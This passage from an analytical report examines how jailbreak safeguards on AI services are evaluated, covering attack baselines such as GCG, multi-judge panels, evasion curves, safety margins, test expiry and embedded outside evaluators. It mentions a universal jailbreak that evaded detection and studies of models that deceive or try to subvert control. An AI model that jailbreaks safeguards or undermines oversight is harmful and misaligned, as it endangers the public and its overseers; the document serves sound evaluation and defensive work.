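The two positions conflict less once the claim is specific. For a model with public parameters, the strong adversary is the realistic one, since nobody can ban or monitor a person who runs the model at home. For a monitored service, a white-box success rate is a poor estimate of current risk, but it shows how much could go wrong if a method leaked or the monitoring failed. A realistic test of such a service should at least include attackers who prepare their prompts elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues come close to this by choosing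 a red team with more skill than novices, which faces the same safeguards and has at least the same resources as novices would.

### Stronger baselines, margins and expiry dates

The most direct improvement is to run several kinds of attack and keep, for each request, the success that took the least effort. This helps only if the attacks fail for different reasons, whereas five versions of GCG with the same affirmative target share the same wrong goal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, applies four families of automated attack to three Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models review every apparent success, and at least four must agree.

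The agreement rule is good at filtering out false successes. If each judge wrongly flagged 12% of harmless answers and missed 15% of harmful ones, independently of the others, the panel would wrongly flag only about 0.1% and miss 16%. Judges tend to make the same errors, so the real improvement is smaller. The panel also reviews only apparent successes, so it cannot recover harmful answers that the first check missed.

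Evasion curves provide more information than success rates because they show how the danger grows with the attacker's effort. They also allow a fair comparison between attacks if each had the same budget. Extrapolating them beyond the longest search is unreliable, because a curve that has stayed flat for four weeks may rise steeply in the fifth if somebody finds a universal jailbreak.

Engineers allow for unknown weaknesses with a safety margin. In the worked example, a developer could require the case to hold even if attackers need only a third of the measured time. The safeguards would then have to delay the red team by about 59 weeks instead of 19.5. Nobody has a sound basis yet for choosing the factor, because improvements in attack methods have ranged from almost nothing to very large. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". Anthropic uses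 "safety margin" differently in its account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, where it means blocking many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. That may make the service safer, but it does not correct a weak test.

An expiry date limits how long a developer can rely on an old test. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within one month. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use what they learn. They leave open what to do about harms that take only days.

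A month can be too long when attackers are already well advanced. In the worked example, a person who has spent 24 of the 40 weeks has 36 of the 60 answers, if progress was steady. With a universal jailbreak, they could get the remaining 24 answers in four weeks. The developer therefore needs to know how many attempts are under way as well as how long a new one takes.

A model may also need retesting even if it has not changed. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks compares what a jailbreak unlocks with the tools that attackers already have. For example, a jailbreak that let a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. An old estimate can therefore be too high if public tools have improved, or too low if attack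 methods have. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* accordingly recommends a continuous signal of risk, for instance from a standing jailbreak bounty, instead of a single verdict before release.

### Outside testers with deep access

Independent testers have less reason than employees to stop at a convenient result, and deep access lets them run attacks that testers without it cannot. With such access, government testers from the US and the UK found a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's standard detection, and the company did more in response than patch that one technique. A checkpoint audit like the one done on SecAlign also requires inside access when the model is private.

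Anthropic and OpenAI announced new arrangements for outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use".

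| Company | Evaluator | Announced or published work | Covers jailbreaks by outside users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Red-teaming models, alignment assessments, testing safeguards | Probably |
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, including one on the speed of AI research | Not in the assessment of research speed |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | No |
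| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals during training | No |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in a large training run, and monitoring | Not the stated focus |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of internal alignment tests | No |

Accenture's role comes closest to a test of misuse safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming and safeguard tests among Accenture's tasks, but says no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. The OpenAI projects mostly concern what models do of their own accord. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of tests for behaviours such as deception. These projects are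 useful, but they do not measure how much effort an outsider needs to obtain dangerous help.

The access could support such a measurement. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that evaluators may receive model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator with checkpoints from safety training could search for jailbreaks on each one in turn. The main obstacle is the scope of each project. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

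Publishing the evidence is also difficult. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A report on safeguards would also need redactions, because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. The evaluator could still publish the hours spent, the kinds of attack and access used, and the judge's error rates. Readers could then assess the attack baseline without learning how to repeat the attack.
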